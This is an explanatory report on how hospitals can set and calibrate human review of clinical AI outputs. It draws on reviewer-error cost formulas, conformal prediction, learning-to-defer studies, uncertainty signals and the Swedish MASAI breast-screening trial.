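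Double faults are rare, so an audit needs many cases. At the example's error rates, a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass the test in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. If the result is neither a pass nor a clear fail, the hospital has to assess more cases or restrict the model's use. Few hospitals could afford to have experts determine the right answer in 20,000 cases, and a new version of the model would require a new audit.

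Amoei and colleagues know of no published audit that has filled in the four cells for unaided clinicians and a fixed LLM on a hospital's own cases. The method suits diagnosis better than paperwork, because a clinician who reviews an AI-written discharge summary has usually not written a separate one to compare it with. For drafts, the equivalent measure is the share of the model's real errors that remain after the clinician signs the document, as in the children's emergency trial.

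### Judging first, changing the order and training

The heart-sound study found no benefit from cognitive forcing, which here means making participants judge before they see the AI's answer so that it doesn't bias them. In the last block, participants who judged first rejected 52% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 65% among those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, a gap this large could be chance (p ≈ 0.09, recalculated from the published averages). Amoei and colleagues also cite a 2014 trial in which teaching medical students cognitive forcing strategies did not reduce their diagnostic errors.

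In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether 70 US physicians did better when a customised version of GPT-4 gave its opinion before or after they made their own judgment. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. They averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that was not statistically significant. The physicians who judged first had averaged 75% before they saw the AI's opinion. On final diagnoses and next steps alone, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who saw it second.

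The AI's answers contained no planted errors, so the trial is better evidence of the value of good advice than of whether physicians catch bad advice. When physicians saw the AI's opinion after giving their own, their scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. In contrast, the pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* changed their minds for the worse more often than for the better. How much a clinician gains by deferring to the AI depends on how often it is right, which the clinician may not know.

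The order also affected the AI. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it answered first and in 48% when it answered second, even though it was instructed to disregard the clinician's answer. An AI that repeats the clinician's ideas cannot serve as an independent check on them. A hospital can avoid this by running the AI on the patient's record alone and adding the clinician's opinion afterwards.

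Another common proposal is to show clinicians explanations of the AI's recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of LLMs as a source of second opinions, cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. In a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

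Training has not solved the problem either. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician, the physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the model's suggestions. Ashoo reports average scores of 76% for physicians with flawed suggestions and 90% for those with sound ones. About 70% of each group consulted the model. If the errors did not affect the others, the gap among those who consulted it was about 20 points.

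Ashoo concludes that the training made no difference, but the trial cannot show this because every physician had taken the course, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the 14-point gap may reflect the benefit of sound suggestions. It shows that physicians were still vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training.

After its study, NYU Langone linked every fact in an AI-generated summary to its source. The links should help doctors quickly check statements they doubt, such as a wrongly expanded abbreviation. They cannot help with facts the summary leaves out, and they work only if the doctor opens them.

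Amoei and colleagues still recommend that clinicians judge first, but they would have an independent second clinician settle any disagreement with the model. This could have helped in the heart-sound study, where participants' first verdicts held up while the AI deteriorated, but revising those verdicts made them less accurate. In the last block, every correct first verdict conflicted with the AI, so each would have gone to a second clinician.

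In the hypothetical audit, 140 of the 1,000 cases would go to a second clinician because only one of the two readers was right. The 15 cases in which both were wrong would go too, but only if the readers had given different answers, since matching wrong answers would not prompt a review.

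## How is the threshold for human review calculated?

A second clinician's time is expensive, so a hospital has to decide which outputs justify it. The usual starting point is C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which works out when a pattern-recognition system should leave a case unclassified. Under Chow's rule, the system passes a case to a person when the expected harm of an unreviewed error exceeds the cost of review. Hospitals need to adapt the rule because human reviewers make mistakes too.

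### Chow's rule

Suppose a review takes $10 of a clinician's time and an uncorrected error does $10,000 of harm. If an output has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, releasing it without review costs $50 on average, so a $10 review is worthwhile. If the chance is 0.05%, the expected harm is only $5 and the review isn't worth its cost. The break-even point is 0.1%, which is the cost of a review divided by the harm of an error.

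A hospital only has to know whether the chance of error is above or below the threshold, not the exact figure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a 20% threshold. In that case, it makes no difference whether an answer has a 12% or 4% chance of being wrong, because both are below 20%.

The estimate still has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of such methods, warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when a system estimates its confidence from data, because the estimates are inexact. Low thresholds make this problem worse because bad estimates become hard to detect. If a model gives each of 1,000 outputs a 0.1% chance of error, they should contain one error on average. But even if the true rate were 0.2%, there would be a 14% chance of finding no errors.

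### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Chow's rule takes for granted that the reviewer gets the case right. A more realistic calculation needs five quantities:

- p, the chance that the output is wrong
- H, the harm an error does
- c, the cost of a review
- d, the chance that the reviewer catches and corrects an error
- f, the chance that the reviewer spoils a correct output

Releasing the output without review has an expected cost of pH. Reviewing it costs c, plus the harm from errors the reviewer misses, p(1 − d)H, plus the harm from correct outputs the reviewer spoils, (1 − p)fH. Review therefore pays when

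pH > c + p(1 − d)H + (1 − p)fH

Moving every term that contains p to the left gives the threshold:

p > (c + fH) ÷ (dH + fH)

For a perfect reviewer (d = 1 and f = 0), this reduces to Chow's rule. The table shows the threshold when H is $10,000. The 60% reviewer comes from the example of 10,000 drafts, and 15.8% is the detection rate of the junior clinicians in the experiment Ashoo describes.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | $10 review, spoils nothing | $10 review, spoils 1% of correct outputs | Free review, spoils 1% of correct outputs |
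|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.17% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 15.8% | 0.63% | 6.5% | 6.0% |

If reviewers introduce errors into just 1% of correct drafts, the threshold rises about tenfold, because correct drafts far outnumber those with errors. In the example, 100 errors remain among 10,000 drafts after the automated checks. A reviewer who catches 60% of them removes 60 errors, but adds 99 by introducing errors into 1% of the 9,900 correct drafts. This review leaves 39 more errors than before, so patients would be better off without it even if it were free.

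The 1% figure is hypothetical, and the real rate can be higher. In the first block of the heart-sound study, participants overruled at least 10% of the AI's correct recommendations. Clinicians who edit discharge summaries probably make far fewer changes of this kind, but few of the trials that count missed errors also report how often reviewers wrongly change correct output.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) also adds the reviewer's mistakes to the cost of review. It then calculates the most that a review can cost and still be worthwhile by dividing the saving in error costs by the share of cases sent for review, but this calculation assumes a perfect reviewer. In the example of 10,000 drafts, a review by the 60% reviewer is worth up to $60 if the reviewer spoils no sound drafts, but minus $39 if the reviewer spoils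 1% of them.

### What to do about weak reviewers

Under the formula, a weaker reviewer has a higher threshold, so fewer outputs are worth reviewing. This applies even when a hospital discovers that its reviewers miss most errors and may want them to review more outputs.

An output below the threshold is not necessarily safe to release. For example, an output with a 5% chance of error falls below the 6.5% threshold for a reviewer who catches 15.8% of errors and spoils 1% of correct outputs. Releasing it costs $500 on average, compared with $526 if this person reviews it. A specialist who charges $30, catches 90% of errors and spoils 0.1% of correct outputs would reduce the expected cost to about $90. The formula only compares release with review by a particular person. A hospital can also find a better reviewer, give the present one better evidence, or stop using the AI for that kind of case.

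The hospital also needs to measure d on cases that the model gets wrong, because clinicians do worse on these cases and a detection rate from an ordinary mix will be too high. Deferral, or passing a case from the system to a clinician, may lower the rate further. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who were told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model at all. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to clinicians reading a missing prediction as evidence that there is nothing to find. If so, the wording of the message sent with a deferred case can affect how many errors the reviewer catches.

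### How accurate an AI must be if nurses rely on it

Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, started from the user and calculated how accurate an AI must be, given how far nurses rely on it. In the simplest version of the simulation, a nurse makes an error only by following wrong advice:

error rate = reliance × (1 − AI accuracy)

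Reliance is the chance that the nurse follows the AI. It rises with the AI's accuracy and the complexity of the task, and falls with the nurse's experience. If the AI is 90% accurate, a novice with a complex task follows it about 94% of the time, which gives an error rate of about 9.4% (0.94 × 0.10).

| Nurse and task | AI accuracy needed for under 5% errors | For under 10% | For under 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
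| Novice, complex task | 94.9% | 89.4% | 77.9% |
| Ten years' experience, simple task | 90.9% | 80.6% | 53.9% |

The first version of the calculation assumes that a nurse who overrides the AI is always right, so experienced nurses seem to manage with a less accurate AI. A second version adds the errors nurses make when they override. On simple tasks, experienced nurses override even a perfect AI 43% of the time. If they are right 80% of the time on their own, they still make errors in 8.6% of cases (0.43 × 0.20). If they are right only 70% of the time, no AI can bring the error rate below 10%.

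The second version fits into the review formula. A nurse who overrides the AI catches an error if the nurse is right and spoils a correct output if not. If review is free, the threshold equals the nurse's own error rate, however much the nurse relies on the AI. A nurse who is wrong 20% of the time improves the result only if the AI is wrong more than 20% of the time.

This holds only if nurses are as likely to override good advice as bad. Reviewers who can tell the two apart can improve on an AI that is more accurate than they are. When Tajima let novices catch more of the wrong recommendations, the accuracy needed to keep errors on complex tasks under 20% fell from 78% to as low as 52%.

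The exact percentages deserve little weight. The data on reliance come from 3,502 laypeople who used software to predict whether people on speed dates would want to meet again. Tajima based the effects of experience and task complexity on theory and earlier research rather than fitting them to data. The simulation is better evidence that the required accuracy depends on the user and the task, so a single accuracy standard for all users and tasks would be a mistake.

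### Risk and coverage

Chow's rule applies to one case at a time. To see how a threshold affects a whole service, developers plot risk against coverage. They sort past cases by the model's confidence and calculate the error rate if the system released only the most confident 10%, then 20%, and so on. The share of cases released is the coverage, and the error rate among them is the risk. If the model's confidence is informative, risk rises with coverage until it reaches the model's overall error rate at 100%. Selective prediction means choosing a point on this curve and letting the system answer only the cases up to that point.

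*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 5,000 notes about bone and joint problems in English, Hindi and Punjabi. The system sorted the notes into six categories. It deferred a note if its confidence was low, if the text did not support the category, or if the language made a mistake more likely. The table shows counts calculated from the published rates.

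| | Notes | Wrong category |
|---|---|---|
| Release every note | 5,000 | 1,425 (28.5%) |
| Released under the deferral rule | 3,615 | 564 (15.6%) |
| Deferred to a clinician | 1,385 | 861 (62%) |

The rule sent clinicians 28% of the notes, which contained 60% of the errors. If clinicians caught 60% of the errors in those notes, they would miss 344, leaving 908 in total when the errors in unreviewed notes are included. A risk–coverage curve usually omits the errors that clinicians miss, so it makes deferral look safer than it is.

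A model's overall accuracy limits how much a confidence score can improve accuracy on the cases it answers. If a model is right in 5% of cases and a hospital wants it to answer 10% of them, at most half of its answers can be right. Jiang and colleagues found this problem when they tested language models on diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000. The best of eight small models, which a hospital could run on its own computers, put the correct diagnosis first for 4.6% of patients. Even if a confidence score perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, its accuracy could not exceed 46% at 10% coverage. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, was right for 22.4% of patients, so the limit did not affect it at that coverage.

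Coverage can also vary between patients. Jiang and colleagues built a program that compares a patient's findings with published disease profiles and endorses its first suggestion only when it is confident. It endorsed no suggestions for the 217 sampled patients with one or two recorded findings, but endorsed its first suggestion for about a quarter of those with more than fifteen. Yet its first suggestion was right for 19.4% of the patients with one or two findings, not much below the 24.0% for those with eight to eleven. Patients with few recorded findings, such as those at a first appointment, would therefore be the least likely to benefit from a faster answer.

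### Learning whom to ask

A confidence threshold does not account for the clinician, who may also struggle with the cases where the model has low confidence. Learning to defer trains a second program, the router, to predict whether the model or the clinician will do better on each case. In effect, this allows d and f to vary from case to case.

CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research, was an early medical example. It learned from the AI's confidence score, a clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each of a set of past cases. On a large set of UK mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and it would have cut clinicians' workload by two-thirds. These results came from replaying past cases, so they don't show how clinicians would behave if they received only the cases that CoDoC deferred.

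Theorists have proved guarantees for several forms of learning to defer. Typically, the guarantee is that as the training data grow, the average loss from errors and referrals approaches the lowest that any router could achieve. This does not limit the risk to a particular patient, and it is of little use to a hospital with only a few hundred labelled cases.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested the method on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The AI alone was right in 92.0% of judgements about whether a disease was present, and the radiologists alone in 91.9%. A router that chose between the two did no better than the AI alone, at 92.0%. When the researchers added a third option, a radiologist with AI help, accuracy rose to 97.5% and the system deferred 38% of cases.

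The router could reach 97.5% when it was given only the disease in question and no information about the image. It seems to have learned which reader was best for each disease, not which X-rays were difficult. A hospital that had measured each reader's accuracy could write such a rule on a sheet of paper. The researchers also had to pool the radiologists' readings into a single composite reader, because different radiologists had read different images. Individual radiologists may differ from the composite.

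On two larger sets of X-rays, the router did improve on both the AI and the radiologists when it lacked the third option. But the researchers had to simulate the AI's answers and the radiologists' assisted readings for those sets.

### What conformal methods promise

Conformal prediction uses past labelled cases to set a cut-off with a statistical guarantee. In a system that predicts whether a patient will die within two years, it works as follows:

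1. The hospital sets aside patients whose outcomes it knows and whose records did not help to train the model.
2. For each patient, it calculates a score: one minus the probability that the model gave to the true outcome.
3. It sorts the scores and picks a cut-off. With 31 patients and a 10% error limit, the cut-off is the 29th lowest score.
4. For a new patient, the system scores both possible outcomes and lists those at or below the cut-off.

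If the list contains only survival, the system releases the case without review. If it contains only death, the system flags the patient as urgent. If it contains both or neither, a clinician reviews the case as usual.

The list is guaranteed to contain the true outcome for at least 90% of patients on average. This guarantee holds for any model, but new patients must resemble the earlier ones closely enough that their order of arrival would not matter, a condition called exchangeability.

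An average over all patients can hide poor results for a minority. Singh and colleagues point out that a system can reach 90% coverage overall by covering 96% of people in the common group and less than 1% of those in the rare group. Calculating a separate cut-off for each outcome extends the 90% guarantee to each group. Across 15 datasets, mostly from outside medicine, this raised coverage of rare cases by an average of 62 percentage points.

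Conformal risk control replaces the question of whether a list contains the truth with a limit on expected harm. The user scores the harm of each possible mistake, for example 1 for a fatal dose and 0.1 for a harmless omission, and the method sets a cut-off that keeps the average below a chosen level. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, distinguish two promises that such a method can make about the outputs a system releases:

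- Total risk: the expected harm from released outputs, divided by the number of all patients, stays below the limit.
- Selective risk: the expected average harm per released output stays below the limit.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, sets a limit of 1% and counts each error as 1. A promise about total risk allows ten errors on average, however few outputs the system releases. If it releases only 50, ten errors would make 20% of them wrong. A promise about selective risk would limit the expected error rate among those 50 to 1%. A hospital with a fixed limit on total harm might choose the first promise, but a patient who receives a released output has more reason to care about the second.

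Both guarantees apply to averages over many repetitions, so a single month can exceed the limit by chance without violating them. Neither covers errors that clinicians miss in the cases sent for review.

### Too few patients to certify

It is hard to collect enough cases of rare diseases for a guarantee. Jiang and colleagues' data included 4,780 patients with very rare diseases. Among the tenth of these patients for whom its confidence was highest, the program that matches findings to disease profiles was right 81% of the time. The researchers then calculated what it would take to certify an error rate of at most 20%, with a 10% chance that the certificate is wrong.

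Showing that the error rate is below the 20% limit would take about 2,660 endorsed diagnoses. Since the program endorses a diagnosis for only one patient in ten, a hospital would need about 26,600 patients with very rare diseases. The number is so large because the measured error rate, 19%, is just below the limit. With a limit of 30%, about 50 endorsed diagnoses would be enough.

Even 26,600 might not be enough, because patients with the same disease are not independent. If the program recognises the disease in one patient, it will probably recognise it in the next patient who has it. Jiang and colleagues estimate that their sample of 939 such patients carried as much information as 268 to 322 independent ones.

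The guarantee is also less reliable for diseases that are new to the hospital. The researchers repeatedly split their data into one part to set the cut-off and another to test it. The error rate exceeded the guaranteed limit in 13–23% of splits when both parts could contain the same diseases, and in 11–44% when the test diseases were absent from the first part. The ranges overlap, but the upper figure is nearly twice as high for new diseases. Any hospital that sees rare diseases will regularly encounter some that are missing from its past cases.

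### When a disease becomes less common

A guarantee can hold as stated and still not protect the patients who most need it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this with the two-year survival task in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*. They trained models on one group of lung cancer patients and applied them to another group with a lower death rate, in which 28 of 123 patients died within two years. They randomly divided the second group 200 times, each time using 31 patients to adjust the model's probabilities to the lower death rate, 31 to set the conformal cut-off and 61 to test the result. The table gives the averages for a model based on clinical data.

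| Method | Patients sent for review | Patients who died and had been released without review |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, no adjustment | 100% | 0% |
| One cut-off, adjusted for the death rate | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Separate cut-offs for death and survival | 95.6% | 1.7% |

In a typical test group, fourteen patients went on to die, and the adjusted system released about five of them. This did not show in the usual summary figures. The list of outcomes still contained the true one for 91% of patients, as guaranteed, and the review workload had fallen by more than half.

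An overall limit on errors allows them to be concentrated in one group. If 22.8% of patients die and the system may be wrong for 10% of all patients, all of its errors could be among those who die. The overall limit therefore guarantees that the system is right for only 56% of the patients who die (1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.228). If an outcome affects 10% of patients or fewer, the system could be wrong for every patient who has it.

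Separate cut-offs fixed the problem mainly by sending almost everyone back to a clinician. With a 10% limit, the method needs at least nine deaths among the patients used to set the cut-off. With fewer, it must keep death on every patient's list of possible outcomes, so the system cannot release anyone from review. A group of 31 patients contained only seven deaths on average. Larger groups reduced review, but never below about 84%, and they left fewer patients to test the cut-off on.

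The adjustment is not always the cause. A second model, based on features of the patients' scans, released 41% of the patients who died, with or without the adjustment. The results also varied widely between divisions because there were only 28 deaths, so the 39% is a rough figure. Li and colleagues recommend that hospitals directly count the patients with the disease whom the system releases without review. This check is simple, but for two-year survival the hospital would have to wait two years for the result.

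### Who decides how much harm an error does?

Chow's rule and the reviewer formula both need a value for H, and there is no agreed way to set one. Tajima notes that the tolerable error rate depends on the clinical setting, the severity of possible harm, the amount of supervision and whether the AI supports a decision or makes it. The simulation's targets of 5% to 20% do not come from any validated standard.

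The same error can harm some people more than others. When Jiang and colleagues applied a single rule to patients with rare and less rare diseases, about three in ten of the endorsed diagnoses were wrong. Most of the wrong ones still pointed to the right gene, so the patient would probably have the right test. But some were mix-ups between a disease that a child can inherit from one affected parent and one that requires a faulty gene from both. This could lead to wrong advice about which relatives to test and about the risk to future children, which might matter greatly to a couple who want a baby but hardly at all to an 80-year-old.

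Hospitals and patients also count different harms. Suppose a hospital puts the harm of a wrong apixaban dose at $2,000, the average cost of treating the consequences. A patient who also counts pain, disability and the risk of death might put it at $50,000. If a review costs $10, and the reviewer catches 60% of errors and introduces no new ones, the hospital's threshold is 0.83% and the patient's is 0.03%. For a prescription with a 0.3% chance of error, the patient would want a review and the hospital would not.

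The hospital may set its lower figure out of concern for other patients rather than self-interest, since a clinician who reviews one patient's prescription has less time for those in the waiting room. The people waiting might prefer the hospital's figure for that prescription but the patient's higher figure for their own.

The disagreement matters less if reviewers often spoil correct outputs. If a reviewer spoils 1% of them, the threshold becomes 2.5% for the hospital and 1.7% for the patient, so neither would want the prescription reviewed. Both would gain more from a careful reviewer than from having their own value of H adopted.

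A hospital that sets a review threshold also sets a value for H, even if it never discusses it. If it reviews only outputs with more than a 5% chance of error, and each review costs $10, catches 60% of errors and introduces no new ones, the hospital is implicitly valuing the harm from an error at $333 (10 ÷ (0.6 × 0.05)). A supplier that sells a tool with a fixed cut-off makes this choice for the hospital. Patients can say whether $333 is a fair value for the harm from a wrong dose of a blood thinner, though they are unlikely to have an opinion about a 5% threshold.

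## How should review rise and fall with measured uncertainty?

A review threshold has little use unless the hospital can estimate how likely each output is to be wrong. Software cannot measure that likelihood directly, so it relies on indirect signs of uncertainty. In the apixaban example, the discharge summary gives the dose as 5 mg, although a doctor halved it on the fourth day. The table lists five signals that could send this summary to a clinician and the conditions under which each would fail to do so.

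| Signal | What it measures | When it misses the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The probability the model gives to its own answer | The model overlooked the fourth day's entry |
| Disagreement between repeated runs | How much the answer varies when the model starts afresh | Every run copies the admission note |
| Disagreement between judges | Whether two checking programs reach the same verdict | Both programs rely on the admission note |
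| Size of the conformal prediction set | How many answers the system cannot rule out | The model gave 2.5 mg so little probability that only 5 mg is on the list |
| Test for unfamiliar inputs | How far the case differs from the training data | Patients like this one are common |

### What the signals detect

The easiest signal to obtain is the model's own confidence. Software can ask the model how sure it is, or read the probability the model gave to the words it chose. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, a 2026 paper on setting error limits, warns that the probability of a piece of text may be a poor guide to whether its meaning is correct. For example, "2.5 mg twice daily" and "2.5 mg every 12 hours" give the same dose, but the probability is split between them, so neither figure reflects the model's full confidence in that dose. According to *OmniMed-Jev*, studies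 of medical models have repeatedly found that neither form of confidence reveals much about whether an answer is right. One reason is that the training that makes models more useful also inflates their confidence. Asking the model to be more cautious is not a reliable fix, since *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that prompts alone do not consistently remove overconfidence and that the results depend on the wording.

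In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested two small models on 7,743 multiple-choice exam questions. Their confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 24 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model and language. A simple rescaling removed 82–93% of that gap. However, rescaling does not make a model better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, as *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) points out.

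A hospital that wants to use confidence to choose cases for review needs it to separate right answers from wrong ones. One of Mariya's models, Qwen2.5-7B, got 43.9% of the English questions wrong. In the fifth of questions where it was most confident, it got 9.8% wrong, or about 55 of 563. Its confidence was therefore informative, but not nearly enough to justify releasing those answers unread. Leading models of late 2026 should make far fewer mistakes on such questions, though they may still be confident when they are wrong.

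A model can also learn to report better probabilities. *OmniMed-Jev* trained one to choose from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. In three of four kinds of task, this reduced the error in its reported probabilities by a factor of 9 to 126, with similar accuracy. The method needs a list of possible answers, so it suits diagnosing from a scan better than writing a discharge summary.

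Repeated runs expose guesses well, because a model that invents a date will often invent a different one next time, but they are much less useful for catching mistakes the model makes consistently. Jin and colleagues found that such mistakes were common with questions about medical images. Software that reads scans can run a similar test by switching off random parts of its network and repeating the prediction. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (Pakravan, 2026) applied this test to a model that identified cocaine use disorder from the brain scans of 138 people. The model was right for 80% of them but gave some wrong answers a confidence of up to 95%.

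In the cardiology study, disagreement between judges helped locate errors, but about two-thirds of the missed errors were in claims that both judges accepted.

The size of a conformal prediction set shows how many answers remain possible at a chosen level of coverage. At 90% coverage, Mariya's sets contained 63% to 89% of the options on average, so sending a clinician every case with more than one possible answer would save little work. Even a set with only one answer may be wrong, because the errors that the coverage guarantee permits could all be in such sets.

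Unlike the other signals, tests for unfamiliar inputs do not depend on any model's assessment of the answer, so they can raise an alarm when a new scanner has made the model's confidence unreliable. But unusual cases are not always hard, and Zhu recommends choosing the response according to the cause of the uncertainty. A new scanner may call for changes to the model, while a tumour with a blurred edge calls for a second opinion.

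### Errors without any sign of doubt

All five signals can miss a confident error on an ordinary-looking case. Suppose 10,000 drafts contain 100 errors after the automated checks, and the signals flag 2,000 drafts that contain 70 of them. A clinician reading the flagged drafts will encounter an error about once every 29 drafts. The other 8,000 drafts contain the remaining 30 errors, or about one in every 267 drafts.

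Reading all 8,000 unflagged drafts would take four times as long as reading the flagged ones and would find fewer than half as many errors. But if nobody reads any, the hospital will not know whether they contain 30 errors or 300. A random audit is a reasonable compromise, since it would at least show how common the errors are.

### Matching the reviewer to the case

The previous section's formula can also show who should review a case. Suppose a generalist charges $10 and catches 60% of errors, while a specialist charges $30 and catches 90%. A second specialist charges another $30 and catches 90% of the errors the first specialist missed, so the two specialists together catch 99%. For simplicity, this example assumes that no reviewer changes a correct output to an incorrect one.

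A generalist review costs $10 and removes 60% of an output's expected harm, so it is worthwhile when that harm exceeds about $17 (10 ÷ 0.6). A specialist costs $20 more and removes another 30% of the original expected harm, which is worthwhile above about $67 (20 ÷ 0.3). A second specialist costs $30 more and removes another 9%, which is worthwhile above about $333 (30 ÷ 0.09).

| Harm an error would do | 0.1% chance of error | 1% chance of error | 10% chance of error |
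|---|---|---|---|
| $300, such as a repeated test | Sample audit | Sample audit | Generalist |
| $3,000, such as an avoidable night in hospital | Sample audit | Generalist | Specialist |
| $30,000, such as a major bleed | Generalist | Specialist | Two independent specialists |

The value of a second specialist's review depends on how independent the two specialists' errors are. If the second catches only half of what the first missed, the expected harm must exceed $600 to justify the second review. The specialists should therefore judge each case without seeing each other's verdicts, though they may still find the same cases hard.

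A single figure for harm also hides features that should affect the level of review. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes a four-tier scheme for delegating tasks to AI. The scheme raises the level when harm would be severe or irreversible, time is short, the evidence is uncertain or conflicting, or a decision could treat some groups unfairly. One tier keeps physicians in charge of high-stakes judgements whose errors would be hard to detect or undo.

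*Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) makes a similar argument about machines that assist in surgery or move patients. It argues that how much a machine may do should depend on its competence and also on whether staff could detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse or treat the harm, and whether the damage would stay limited. The same questions apply to paperwork. A wrong apixaban dose is easier to catch on a ward, where nurses and pharmacists see the patient's chart every day, than in a summary that reaches the patient at home.

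A hospital has good reason to set a minimum level of review where harm would be irreversible, regardless of the signals. The top-right and bottom-left cells of the table have the same expected harm, but the bottom-left cell relies on an estimate of 0.1%, which is much harder to check than one of 10%.

A doubtful case does not always need a full review. Zhu proposes that software choose between accepting its answer, asking a short question and passing the case on, and that it ask only when the reply is likely to be worth the interruption. For the apixaban summary, it could ask the ward whether anyone had changed the dose.

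### Telling a clinician that the model has abstained

In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 259 US clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure and COPD (a chronic lung disease) were each contributing to hospital patients' acute respiratory failure, and to choose treatments.

The clinicians assessed three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI scored each of the three conditions from 0 to 100. The researchers selected 28 of the AI's predictions, only 10% of which were correct, and showed them to 125 of the clinicians. The other 134 instead saw the message "the model defers to you" beside the AI's scores for the remaining conditions. The table covers only these 28 predictions.

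| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Missed, when the condition was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diagnosed, when the condition was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |

Hiding the bad predictions restored most of the lost accuracy by reducing false diagnoses, but clinicians still missed more conditions than they had without AI. The rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% could be due to chance, but a 35% relative rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. The patients assessed without AI always came first, so fatigue or practice may also have affected the comparison.

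Jabbour and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Clinicians may take an abstention to mean that the condition is absent. They may give more weight to the conditions that still have scores, because those come to mind more easily. Or the message may make the case seem harder and lead them to overthink it. Better instructions would not easily prevent the first misreading, since everyone in the group had already confirmed that an abstention expressed no opinion.

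These results are a reason not to leave a gap in a list of predictions. A safer message might read "Pneumonia not assessed. Please judge this yourself", and the software could require an answer on pneumonia before it shows the other scores. The study tested only one message, so a hospital would need to test any alternative. It should count missed diagnoses and treatments separately, because overall accuracy was almost the same with the predictions hidden as with no AI.

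### One reader or two in breast screening

The best evidence on graded review comes from breast screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, although only about five or six women in a thousand turn out to have cancer. In 2021 and 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomised 105,934 women to this double reading or to a procedure in which an AI risk score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram.

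In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1–9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score, and for scores of 8–10 they could also see marks on suspicious areas after a first look without them. Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for further tests. An early safety analysis counted the cancers radiologists found in the AI group at each risk level.

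| AI score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The 7% of women with the highest score had 85% of the cancers found, so the second radiologist mostly read examinations where a second reading was likely to matter. The manufacturer had designed the scale to give each score to about 10% of examinations. A hospital that adopts such a tool should therefore check how the scores are distributed among its own patients, since this determines the workload.

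The table cannot show which cancers the readers missed. For that, the trial followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports the final detection rates, and the other final results come from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

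| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading also reduced the number of readings by 44%. The trial mainly aimed to show that AI support would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. It succeeded narrowly, because the results are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*, based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

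The improvement in sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2, so most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have appeared within two years. The next screening might have found some of them later, when they were harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, a possibility that Lång and colleagues raised when the early analysis found 60 cancers confined to the milk ducts with AI and 38 without.

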